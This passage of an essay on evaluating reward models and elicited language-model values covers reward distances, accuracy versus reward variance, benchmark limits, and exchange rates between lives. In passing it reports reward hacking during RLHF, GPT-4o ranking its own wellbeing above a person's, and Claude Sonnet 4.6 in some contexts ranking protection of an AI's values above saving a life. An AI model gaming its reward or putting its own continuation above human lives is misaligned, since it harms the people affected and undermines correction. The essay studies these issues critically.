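They also dispute the practical value of STARC. They call its gain in accuracy marginal, which seems too harsh when STARC's 0.873 is compared with 0.778 for the published form of EPIC, but the variants of DARD that came close to STARC give the complaint some support. They also find STARC's use of value functions "somewhat contradictory", because the point of comparing reward functions directly was to avoid long computations. This is a fair complaint for large environments, where the evaluator has to train a neural network to estimate $V^\pi$, though that is still less work than finding the best policy.

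Nyanhongo and colleagues tested their distance in settings that include StarCraft II and hospital records. In one experiment, they used it to classify agents by their inferred rewards. They report that it placed rewards from the same agent closer together, and rewards from different agents farther apart, than competing distances did. This task differs from predicting how much a person would lose. A better canonical form can remove shaping from an incomplete sample, but it can't recover the reward for a catastrophe missing from the sample.

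All of these distances also require a true reward function, or a good stand-in, for comparison. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the main distance-based methods, and recommends them for datasets that include the true rewards. Such rewards are available for simulated mazes and robot arms but not for human judgments of a chatbot's answers, so developers of language models more often check how accurately a reward model predicts which answer people prefer.

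## Reward models judged by accuracy and by the size of their mistakes

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, so that it outputs a single score for an answer instead of predicting the next word. They ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model so that its scores predict those choices. A chatbot then learns to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the chatbot the policy.

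The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A difference of 1.1 means that three people in four prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 4.6 means that 99 in 100 do. For each pair in the data, training adds a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})})$. The penalty is 0.05 if the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. The formula ignores the consequences of giving the worse answer, so for the same score difference, the penalty is the same whether the choice is between two good paragraphs or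 between a safe drug dose and a lethal one.

### Accuracy as a Kendall coefficient

Developers mostly judge the finished reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as

$$\text{acc}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(y)-r_G(y'))\bigr]$$

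where $r_G$ is the true reward and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of test pairs.

Suppose the test covers all $N$ pairs in a list of answers and there are no ties. The pairs that the reward model gets wrong are then the swaps, so its accuracy is $1 - K/N$. The Kendall coefficient is $1 - 2K/N$, and therefore

$$\tau = 2 \times \text{acc} - 1$$

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) derive this identity in *Signal and Noise* to check whether small language models rank training datasets in the same order as large ones, but the algebra is the same for reward models. For example, an accuracy of 90% gives a coefficient of 0.8.

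Many benchmarks have only one pair of answers for each prompt, so each prompt is a list of two with a coefficient of 1 or −1. The average over all prompts is again twice the accuracy minus one. Accuracy is therefore a uniform distance and, like the Kendall distance, counts every mistake equally, however serious it is. If the five outcomes from the earlier example are five possible answers, reward models that make errors 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 40%, 90% and 60%, and the model with 90% accuracy scores a catastrophic answer above a good one.

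A reward model's accuracy depends on which test pairs a benchmark's builders include. If one pair in a thousand contrasts a safe dose with a lethal one, a model that gets that pair wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Razin and colleagues question accuracy for a different reason. They study training by policy gradient, which makes an answer more or less likely according to its score. The policy $\pi$ tries to maximise

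$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the chatbot as it was at the start. How fast the policy improves depends on the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy currently gives. It can also be written with two answers, $y$ and $y'$, drawn independently from the policy:

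$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\bigr]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, but only for answers that the policy is likely to give. Suppose a reward model scores the five outcomes exactly as the person does. If the policy gives A, B, C and D equally often and never gives E, the variance is 1.25. If it gives all five equally often, the variance is 1,553.

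The first theorem shows that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. A low variance makes the gradient small, so each update changes the policy very little. Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient can't grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives are small too.

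The paper's second theorem compares two reward models for the same policy when there are $n$ possible answers. One has perfect accuracy, but training the policy on it raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly. The other has an accuracy of at most $2/n$, but training on it raises the true reward quickly as long as the policy already gives a certain good answer with reasonable probability.

The perfectly accurate model puts all answers in the right order but gives almost the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. If it puts the rest in reverse order, only the pairs that include the good answer can be right. There are $n - 1$ of those among $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/n$. With a thousand possible answers, the accuracy is then at most 0.2% and the Kendall coefficient at most −0.996.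 Yet a policy that follows this model gives a good answer, so its regret can be small.

The proof of this theorem assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every answer and that training uses exact gradients. Neither is true of a real chatbot, so experiments are needed to test whether the result applies to one.

Razin and colleagues started with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model called ArmoRM in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs of the policy's own answers and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.

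| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on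 the true reward itself.

The negative correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be both perfectly accurate and flat, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. With longer training, the policies that used learned reward models stopped improving sooner, and the true reward could fall. This happens because of reward hacking, where a policy finds answers that score well without being good.

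A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. No reward model was best for every policy. This fits a third theorem, that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on an earlier benchmark, had the highest variance in its scores for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in those scores, but the true reward did not rise to match.

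These findings are about how fast a policy learns, not how much harm an error does. A developer can make up for a flat reward model by training for longer, but longer training doesn't help if the reward model prefers a catastrophe. High variance can make things worse, because the policy then learns the reward model's mistakes faster. Variance also barely changes when a reward model misjudges a rare disaster. If the policy gives E once in a million answers and A, B, C or D the rest of the time, correct scores have a variance of 1.26, while scores that rate E as highly as the others have a variance of 1.25.

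### Benchmark scores and results after training

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which means having the chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or flattening them doesn't change the choice of answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

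Accuracy should therefore predict the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well it predicts both in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In most areas, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the good answer highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

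This score counts wrong choices from sets of four answers, much as Lu and Boutilier count wrong hires, so the identity between pairwise accuracy and Kendall's coefficient doesn't apply. It is still uniform within each area, since picking a slightly flawed answer counts as much as picking a dangerous one.

The overall score is the plain average of the six areas, so a prompt counts for more if its area has fewer prompts, regardless of the stakes. There are 160 prompts about precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and 450 about safety. One failure lowers the overall score by 0.10 points out of 100 if it is about precise instructions and by 0.04 if it is about safety. Ignoring the instruction about the letter u therefore lowers the score almost three times as much as preferring an answer that helps with a harmful request.

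The area with several correct answers partly measures gaps between scores. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This kind of test could distinguish the reward models for the five outcomes, because a model would have to score A to D close together and E far below them to do well.

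For best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had an open chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven existing tests. Each of 113 reward models then chose among the answers. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87.

The RLHF test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, to train the same chatbot with each of 17 reward models, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The chatbot scored 54.1 before this training. A version trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, as expected from their benchmark scores. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced chatbots about as good as the version at 60.3, with no clear gain from a higher benchmark score.

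Some reward models with even higher scores did worse. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, for instance when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained the Tulu policy. They also dropped when PPO used different prompts from those the reward model had learned from. Changing the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot did not fix the problem with different starting models. Other benchmarks similarly failed to predict RLHF results. Razin and colleagues' third theorem is one possible explanation. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own chatbot instead of using the finished model.

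The remaining errors could still be harmful despite the plateau, because an average over nine tasks gives little weight to a rare, serious failure. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so if a policy began to exploit its reward model later, the results would not include the damage. The plateau shows that a difference of a few points in accuracy is weak evidence about how a trained chatbot will perform, even on ordinary tasks.

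### What a large margin of error means

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are when a reward model gets a pair wrong. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) treat this margin as the severity of the error. They argue that a reward model that is narrowly wrong about unclear cases is much better than one that confidently gives high scores to bad answers.

The method uses datasets in which people rate how much better or worse one answer is than another, on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). The reward model learns six thresholds that divide the range of score differences into seven bands, one for each rating. It is trained to place each pair's score difference in the band for the rating people gave.

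Afsharrad and colleagues compared this model with a plain Bradley-Terry model, using the same base model and training data. On the first version of RewardBench, errors fell 35%, from 433 to 282, and their mean margin fell 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501. The plain model had margins as large as 20, and the new one had none above 2.5.

The 87% fall in the mean error margin depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the fall in the number of errors. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would bring its mean error margin down to 0.50, but it would still make the same 433 errors. So the 87% means little unless the two models' scores share a scale. The main text mentions no rescaling, and there is good reason to think the scales differ.

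The reason is a theorem in the same paper. If a model with thresholds puts every training pair in the correct band, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by a number greater than 1 always reduces the penalty, so training can inflate them without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a second penalty on the size of the thresholds, which holds down the scores too. In one of their training runs with this addition, preferred answers settled at scores of about 0 to 2 on new data and rejected answers at about −1 to −2, so the gap between them was only about 1 to 4. A margin of 20, like the plain model's largest, would be far outside that range. A plain Bradley-Terry model also tends to inflate its scores, but it has no thresholds to penalize. At least part of the 87% may therefore come from a difference in scale. Dividing each model's mean error margin by its mean margin on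 correct pairs would make the comparison fairer.

Even on a shared scale, a margin in the model's own scores measures the model's confidence. For a plain Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 3.827 on a wrong pair means the model gave the wrong choice a probability of about 98%. The margin doesn't measure how much a person would lose from that choice. Suppose one reward model scores E above D by 0.1 and another scores D above A by 5. The second error has a margin fifty times as large, but the person loses 3 points from it and 97 from the first.

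The margins of all the errors add up to about 1,657 for the plain model and 141 for the new one. This sum has the same form as the gap-weighted distance, except that the gaps come from the reward model being tested instead of the person. If a reward model gets a choice wrong and badly underestimates how much is at stake, its error will therefore look small.

Afsharrad and colleagues point out that confidence matters during training, because a confidently wrong score pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction. But a small margin gives limited protection. If training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, a wrong margin of $m$ multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by $e^{m/\lambda}$. With the penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ that Malik and colleagues used, a margin of 0.501 multiplies those odds by more than 22,000. Training normally stops long before the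 optimum, so small margins help mainly when the developer doesn't optimise hard.

Afsharrad and colleagues report another result that is better evidence about severity, because it uses the human ratings as a common scale. On 448 test pairs, the new model's predicted rating was off by 1.06 levels on average, and was within one level for 72.5% of pairs. The researchers also fitted thresholds to three finished reward models that had used the ratings in simpler ways, and the best of these was off by 1.73 levels. Learning the thresholds together with the scores therefore helps a model predict how strongly people prefer an answer, although an average error of one level is still large on a seven-point scale.

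The ratings are only a rough measure of stakes. They record how much better a reader finds one answer than another, and a reader may not notice that a fluent answer recommends a lethal dose. The scale also stops at 3, so a catastrophic answer can't receive a stronger rating than a merely bad one.

### Training that weights each pair by its gap

Developers can also weight each training pair according to its gap. One of the simpler methods in Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison multiplies the Bradley-Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong people said the preference was. This is coarse gap weighting, with human ratings as the gaps. With Llama as the base model and one of the two datasets, this method averaged 75.7% on RewardBench, while the threshold method averaged 84.3%. With Mistral and the same dataset, it did slightly better than the threshold method, at 80.0% against 77.9%.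 RewardBench counts all errors equally, so these figures can't be used to tell whether the weights reduced the most serious ones.

Weights between 1 and 3 also have a limited effect. If one model makes more than three times as many errors as another, these weights can't reverse the comparison between them, by the earlier inequality between Kendall and gap-weighted distances. By contrast, the gap between D and E in the five-outcome example is 97 times the gap between A and B.

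A stronger test requires a task where the gaps are known exactly. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses routing and packing problems. In the orienteering problem, for example, a traveller with a fixed distance budget chooses which places to visit, and in what order, to collect the largest total prize. In the knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Calculating the exact value of any solution takes very little computation.

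The policy is a neural network that builds a solution one step at a time. It produces many solutions to each problem, and training compares them in pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of a solution's probability in place of its score. In the unweighted method, a pair that differs by 0.01 counts as much as one that differs by 10. Zhang and colleagues give each pair the weight

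$$\omega = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{\bar{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in value between the two solutions, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap in the current batch, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the weighting. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) They used $\lambda = 0.5$ for orienteering and knapsack problems, so a near tie has a weight of 1, a pair with an average gap has 1.5, and a pair with ten times the average gap has 6.

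Summing these weights over all the swaps in an ordering gives $K + \lambda G/\bar{\Delta}$, a mixture of the Kendall distance and the gap-weighted distance. In the five-outcome example, the average gap is 40.4. With $\lambda = 1$, error 1 scores 6.2 and error 2 scores 3.4, so the harmless reshuffle (error 1) still counts as the worse error. Error 2 counts as worse only when $\lambda$ is above about 2.3.

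The version that Zhang and colleagues tested removes most of this problem. It includes each pair in both directions, with a weight of 1 for the wrong direction and $1 + \lambda\Delta/\bar{\Delta}$ for the right one. When both solutions are equally likely under the policy, the two constant parts cancel, and training pushes the policy towards the better solution in proportion to the gap $\Delta$. It stops pushing when the modelled odds in favour of the better solution reach $1 + \lambda\Delta/\bar{\Delta}$. Training therefore keeps the odds close to even for near ties and favours the better solution more strongly when the difference in value is larger.

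The table gives the average value of the solutions, where higher is better. Neither method had any further training on the larger problems.

| Number of places or items | Orienteering, unweighted | Orienteering, weighted | Knapsack, unweighted | Knapsack, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (knapsack 200) | 33.26 | 33.29 | 57.63 | 57.63 |
| 500 | 35.66 | 74.88 | 108.75 | 126.54 |
| 1,000 | 41.23 | 99.58 | 147.53 | 253.55 |
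| 2,000 | 49.03 | 134.61 | 230.18 | 503.24 |

At the smallest size, weighting makes almost no difference. On orienteering problems with 2,000 places, the unweighted policy collects 29% as much as Compass, a specialised search program, and the weighted policy collects 81%. With further training on larger problems and an extra sampling step, the weighted policy beats Compass by about 5%, but that result isn't due to weighting alone. Weighting does slightly worse in one case, a routing problem with uncertain prizes and 500 places, where the average cost is 16.60, compared with 16.56 without weighting.

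The table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the weighted method also uses both directions of each pair and the unweighted one doesn't. An ordinary policy-gradient method, which uses the values directly, did slightly better than the weighted method on knapsack problems with 500 and 1,000 items. Zhang and colleagues point out that policy-gradient updates are already proportional to the gap. RLHF by policy gradient is therefore gap-weighted too, but its gaps come from a reward model that usually learned from equally weighted pairs.

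Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on exact rewards, which may be hard to obtain elsewhere. For a chatbot, the reward gaps would have to come from human ratings or a reward model. If a reward model scores a catastrophic answer almost as highly as a good one, the weighted method gives the pair little weight. Comparisons also include only solutions the policy has produced, so a disaster it has not yet produced doesn't affect training.

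Dividing by the average gap in the batch also gives a batch of nearly equal solutions the same average weight as one in which some solutions are terrible. This is convenient for routing problems of different sizes, but, like dividing regret by the range, it discards the common unit that a person's utilities could provide.

The routing and packing problems also lack anything like outcome E. At worst, a poor route collects few prizes. The program rules out moves that would break the distance budget or the weight limit before the policy chooses, so the policy never has to learn from a gap how bad those moves are. A chatbot's developer can block some dangerous answers in the same way, but only those someone has anticipated.

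## Comparing the preferences of language models over 500 outcomes

Researchers can infer a language model's values by asking it which of two outcomes it prefers, for many pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving $10 or a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

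### From forced choices to utilities

In each question, the model chooses between two outcomes by replying "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times. They also put the options in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter every time. GPT-4o, for example, consistently preferred $10,000 to a car and the car to $1,000, but when the choice was between the car and $3,000, it picked A in both orders. Averaging over both orders gives each option a frequency of 50%, which the researchers treat as indifference.

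A Thurstonian model turns these frequencies into utilities. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ then depends on the gap between the two means, measured against their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z)$$

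Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the two variances add to 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of 84%, a gap of 2 gives 98%, and a gap of 3 gives 99.9%. The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies, and the means serve as the model's utilities.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about each one. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. This method sorts a list efficiently, but most of its questions are about near ties.

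The larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. A single set of utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

### What cosine similarity averages away

Larger models' utilities were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which treats each model's utilities as a list of numbers and compares the directions of two lists:

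$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the lists are proportional, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. If both lists are standardised, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula becomes

$$\cos(u,v) = 1 - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2$$

Cosine similarity weights each outcome by the square of the disagreement about it. A disagreement of 6 has as much effect as 36 disagreements of 1, so the measure takes magnitude into account, unlike the Kendall distance. But it divides by the number of outcomes, so one large disagreement among 500 can still have little effect.

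Suppose the utilities of a person are standardised and run from −3 for the asteroid impact to just under 3 for the best outcome. (Mazeika and colleagues give −3 to 3 as the scale of their own results.) An AI has the same utilities except that it puts the asteroid impact at 3, which moves it from last place to first. That creates 499 swaps, or 0.4% of all pairs, and the Kendall coefficient is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times 499}{124{,}750} = 0.992$$

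For the cosine, the squares of the person's 500 utilities add up to 500. The asteroid contributes 9 to that sum. In the product of the two lists it contributes −9 instead, while everything else stays the same, so

$$\cos = \frac{500 - 9 - 9}{500} = 0.964$$

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Kendall coefficient | 0.992 |
| Spearman coefficient | 0.988 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.964 |
| Gap-weighted distance, as a share of its maximum | 1.1% |
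| Regret with all 500 outcomes available, as a share of the range | 100% |

The Spearman coefficient is the correlation between the outcomes' positions in the two rankings. The gap-weighted figure is calculated on the assumption that utilities follow a normal distribution. This AI scores as almost perfect on all four measures of overall similarity, even though it would choose the asteroid impact over every other outcome on the list.

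Harmless noise could also produce a cosine of 0.964. The formula for standardised utilities gives the same value if the AI instead misjudges every outcome by about 0.27 in random directions. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. By this measure, the AI that wants an asteroid impact is almost as similar to the person as the simulated Sanders is to the simulated Ocasio-Cortez.

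The cosine also depends on the number of outcomes. The same error would give a cosine of 0.64 with 50 outcomes and 0.996 with 5,000, so adding outcomes about kayaks and parrots makes the AI look better.

Mazeika and colleagues' second measure of convergence has the same weakness. They grouped each model with its four nearest neighbours in general knowledge, calculated the standard deviation of the five models' scores for each outcome, and averaged over outcomes. If four models scored the asteroid impact at −3 and the fifth scored it at 3, this average would rise by about 0.005. Convergence between models also doesn't show that their preferences are close to people's, because models that learned from similar data could share the same mistake.

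For a comparison with people, the researchers simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a small Llama model to reproduce how the assembly's votes split on each question. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This agreement is again a measure of accuracy, so the roughly 240 wrong answers among 2,550 test questions count equally, whether they concern parrots or famines.

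### Exchange rates between lives

The same paper contains a measure that does find specific disagreements. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives and $X$ is the country. Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one the model treats as equivalent to one life in the other. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* uses a similar method and describes the original ranking as running from Nigerians down to Americans, with a ratio of about 20 between them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

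Such a bias would barely lower the cosine similarity. Suppose the slope $a$ is 0.2 for every country. Saving ten times as many people then raises utility by $0.2 \times \ln 10 = 0.46$, so an exchange rate of ten to one corresponds to a difference of 0.46 in $b$. If eleven of the 500 outcomes were of this kind and the model's utility for each were off by 0.46, the cosine would still be about 0.998.

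Another advantage of an exchange rate is that it is measured in lives, a unit that doesn't depend on the model. A person who values all lives equally can therefore read the regret directly from it. For example, a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save one Japanese patient over nine American patients, and eight more people would die than if it had saved the nine.

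The same arithmetic makes exchange rates fragile. With equal slopes, the rate is $e^{(b_j - b_i)/a}$, so it grows exponentially with the difference in $b$, and faster when $a$ is small. A model that hardly responds to the number of people saved would have a small $a$, so even a slight preference for one country would produce a very large rate. A very large rate can therefore mean either a strong bias between countries or a weak response to numbers. Either would be a serious fault in an AI that allocates medical care.

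Critics have mostly objected to the forced choice. *Utility Engineering* acknowledges that a model may deny any preference between countries when asked directly. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares two rating scales for the same countries. GPT-4o rated lives equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and a hierarchy appeared only when it had none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 models. When the models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, 48.2% to 100% of their stated preferences were neutral.

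These results weaken the claim that GPT-4o has a firm ranking of nationalities. They don't show that it would treat people equally when it has to choose, since some decisions, such as who gets a single hospital bed, don't allow a neutral answer. A habit of breaking ties in favour of one country can't fully explain a rate of ten to one if the model gives weight to the number of lives, because nine lives against one is then not a tie. But such a habit could explain the rate for a model with a small $a$.

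The question presents two "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model prefers, but it doesn't say that choosing one group means the other group dies. A model could answer as if it were comparing two pieces of news, and its answer would then reveal little about whom it would save. Mazeika told a critic online that repeated runs produce nearly identical exchange rates. That rules out random error as the main explanation, but a misleading question can also produce consistent answers.

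### Whether the utilities measure stakes

If elicited utilities measured stakes, an evaluator could use them as the gaps in a gap-weighted distance, and cosine similarity would also work better. For example, if the asteroid impact were at −10 on the standardised scale instead of −3, moving it to 10 would lower the cosine to 0.60. The error is hard to detect at −3 partly because the scale barely separates the worst outcomes from merely bad ones.

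The Thurstonian scale comes from how consistently a model chooses. In the five-outcome example, suppose a model always prefers A to B and D to E. Both frequencies are 100%, although the gaps are 1 and 97. If the model is perfectly consistent on all ten pairs, its answers give only the ordering, and the fit has no basis for placing E far below D.

A longer list of outcomes helps only indirectly. When a model always ranks two outcomes the same way, the fitted distance between them depends on the outcomes in between that it sometimes ranks inconsistently. Adding twenty mishaps of increasing severity between D and E would probably increase the fitted distance between them, even though D and E are unchanged. Inconsistency can also result from ignorance. A model that can't tell which of two farming policies would cause a famine will choose between them at random, so the fitted distance will be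 near zero however many lives are at stake.

The best evidence that the utilities mean more than this comes from lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues gave models options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The difference shrank as models grew more capable, as one would expect if the utilities were interval-valued. But an average error over many lotteries can hide a large error about a rare catastrophe, just as an average over outcomes can.

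A more direct test would vary a risk until the preference reverses. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) distinguishes choice tasks, in which a person picks one of two options, from valuation tasks, in which she states the amount that would make them equal. For example, she might name the certain sum she values as much as a 60% chance of winning 30. An experimenter can also find this sum through a list of choices in which only one amount changes. In the same way, GPT-4o's answers about the car show that it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000.

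For the five outcomes, the choice would be between D for certain and a gamble on A with a growing risk of E, as in the lotteries that measured the person's utilities. A model with the same utilities would refuse the gamble once the risk exceeded 3%. Another model might value E at 96, barely below D, and it would accept a risk of up to 75%. Both models always choose D over E, so that question alone can't distinguish them, but the gamble can. (*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* is about apparent inconsistencies between choices and valuations, so the two methods may give different answers.)

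In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a simpler test of whether models respond to more of a good thing at all. They took 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* dataset and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

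| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

One small dip fails this test, and seven different win rates in random order would pass only one time in 5,040, so the models are far from random. Still, a model that sometimes chooses a better version less often than a worse one is a poor way to measure how much better that version is. Passing also doesn't show that a model is sensitive to stakes. A model that chose all seven versions every time would pass with a flat curve, even if the strongest version were a thousand times as good as the weakest.

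Even a perfect measurement would give the AI's own stakes, while the gap-weighted distance needs the person's.

### How much the context changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results were robust by translating the questions, changing the spelling, phrasing and option labels, and inserting long software logs before the question. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated. But correlations over many outcomes could be high even if the utilities of a few important outcomes had changed a lot.

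Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found movement of this kind. They repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, and asked about every pair. They asked the questions either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The average Spearman coefficient between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96, so the broad order hardly changed. Yet on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

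Outcomes such as nuclear war stayed in roughly the same place across contexts, while outcomes about human lives, animals and the AI's own survival moved more. For the 14 outcomes about human lives in different regions, the coefficient between the two least similar contexts was 0.42 for the Qwen model. In its school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. Readers could not detect these shifts from a coefficient of 0.96 for the whole list.

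Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratio between two outcomes' utilities across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratio between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. These ratios differ from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which compare quantities. They also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which Trhlik and colleagues set at "no change". This instability probably explains some of the most extreme shifts, but less of the median shift.

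It is less clear that the models' values changed. A model that writes a Reddit post may choose what suits Reddit, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from the model's guess about what the user expects. Either way, a distance that an evaluator measures in one context may not apply in another, and the differences are largest on some of the questions with the most at stake.

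Preferences between pairs may also fail to predict choices from larger menus. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) increased the number of options in moral dilemmas from two to four and classified the values behind each choice. When models gave advice, their choices reflected wisdom more often and freedom much less often with four options than with two. People's choices also shifted. Some of this is unsurprising, since a new option can express a value that neither of the old ones did. Values inferred from pairs therefore partly depend on which options the pairs contained.

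### Rank, magnitude and first place in personal value profiles

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) reported several measures of how well a chatbot's advice fits the values of the person asking, rather than relying on one. They used questionnaires to score people on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring, and selected 152 varied profiles. Another language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. They then compared these ratings with the person's scores, using only the values relevant to the situation.

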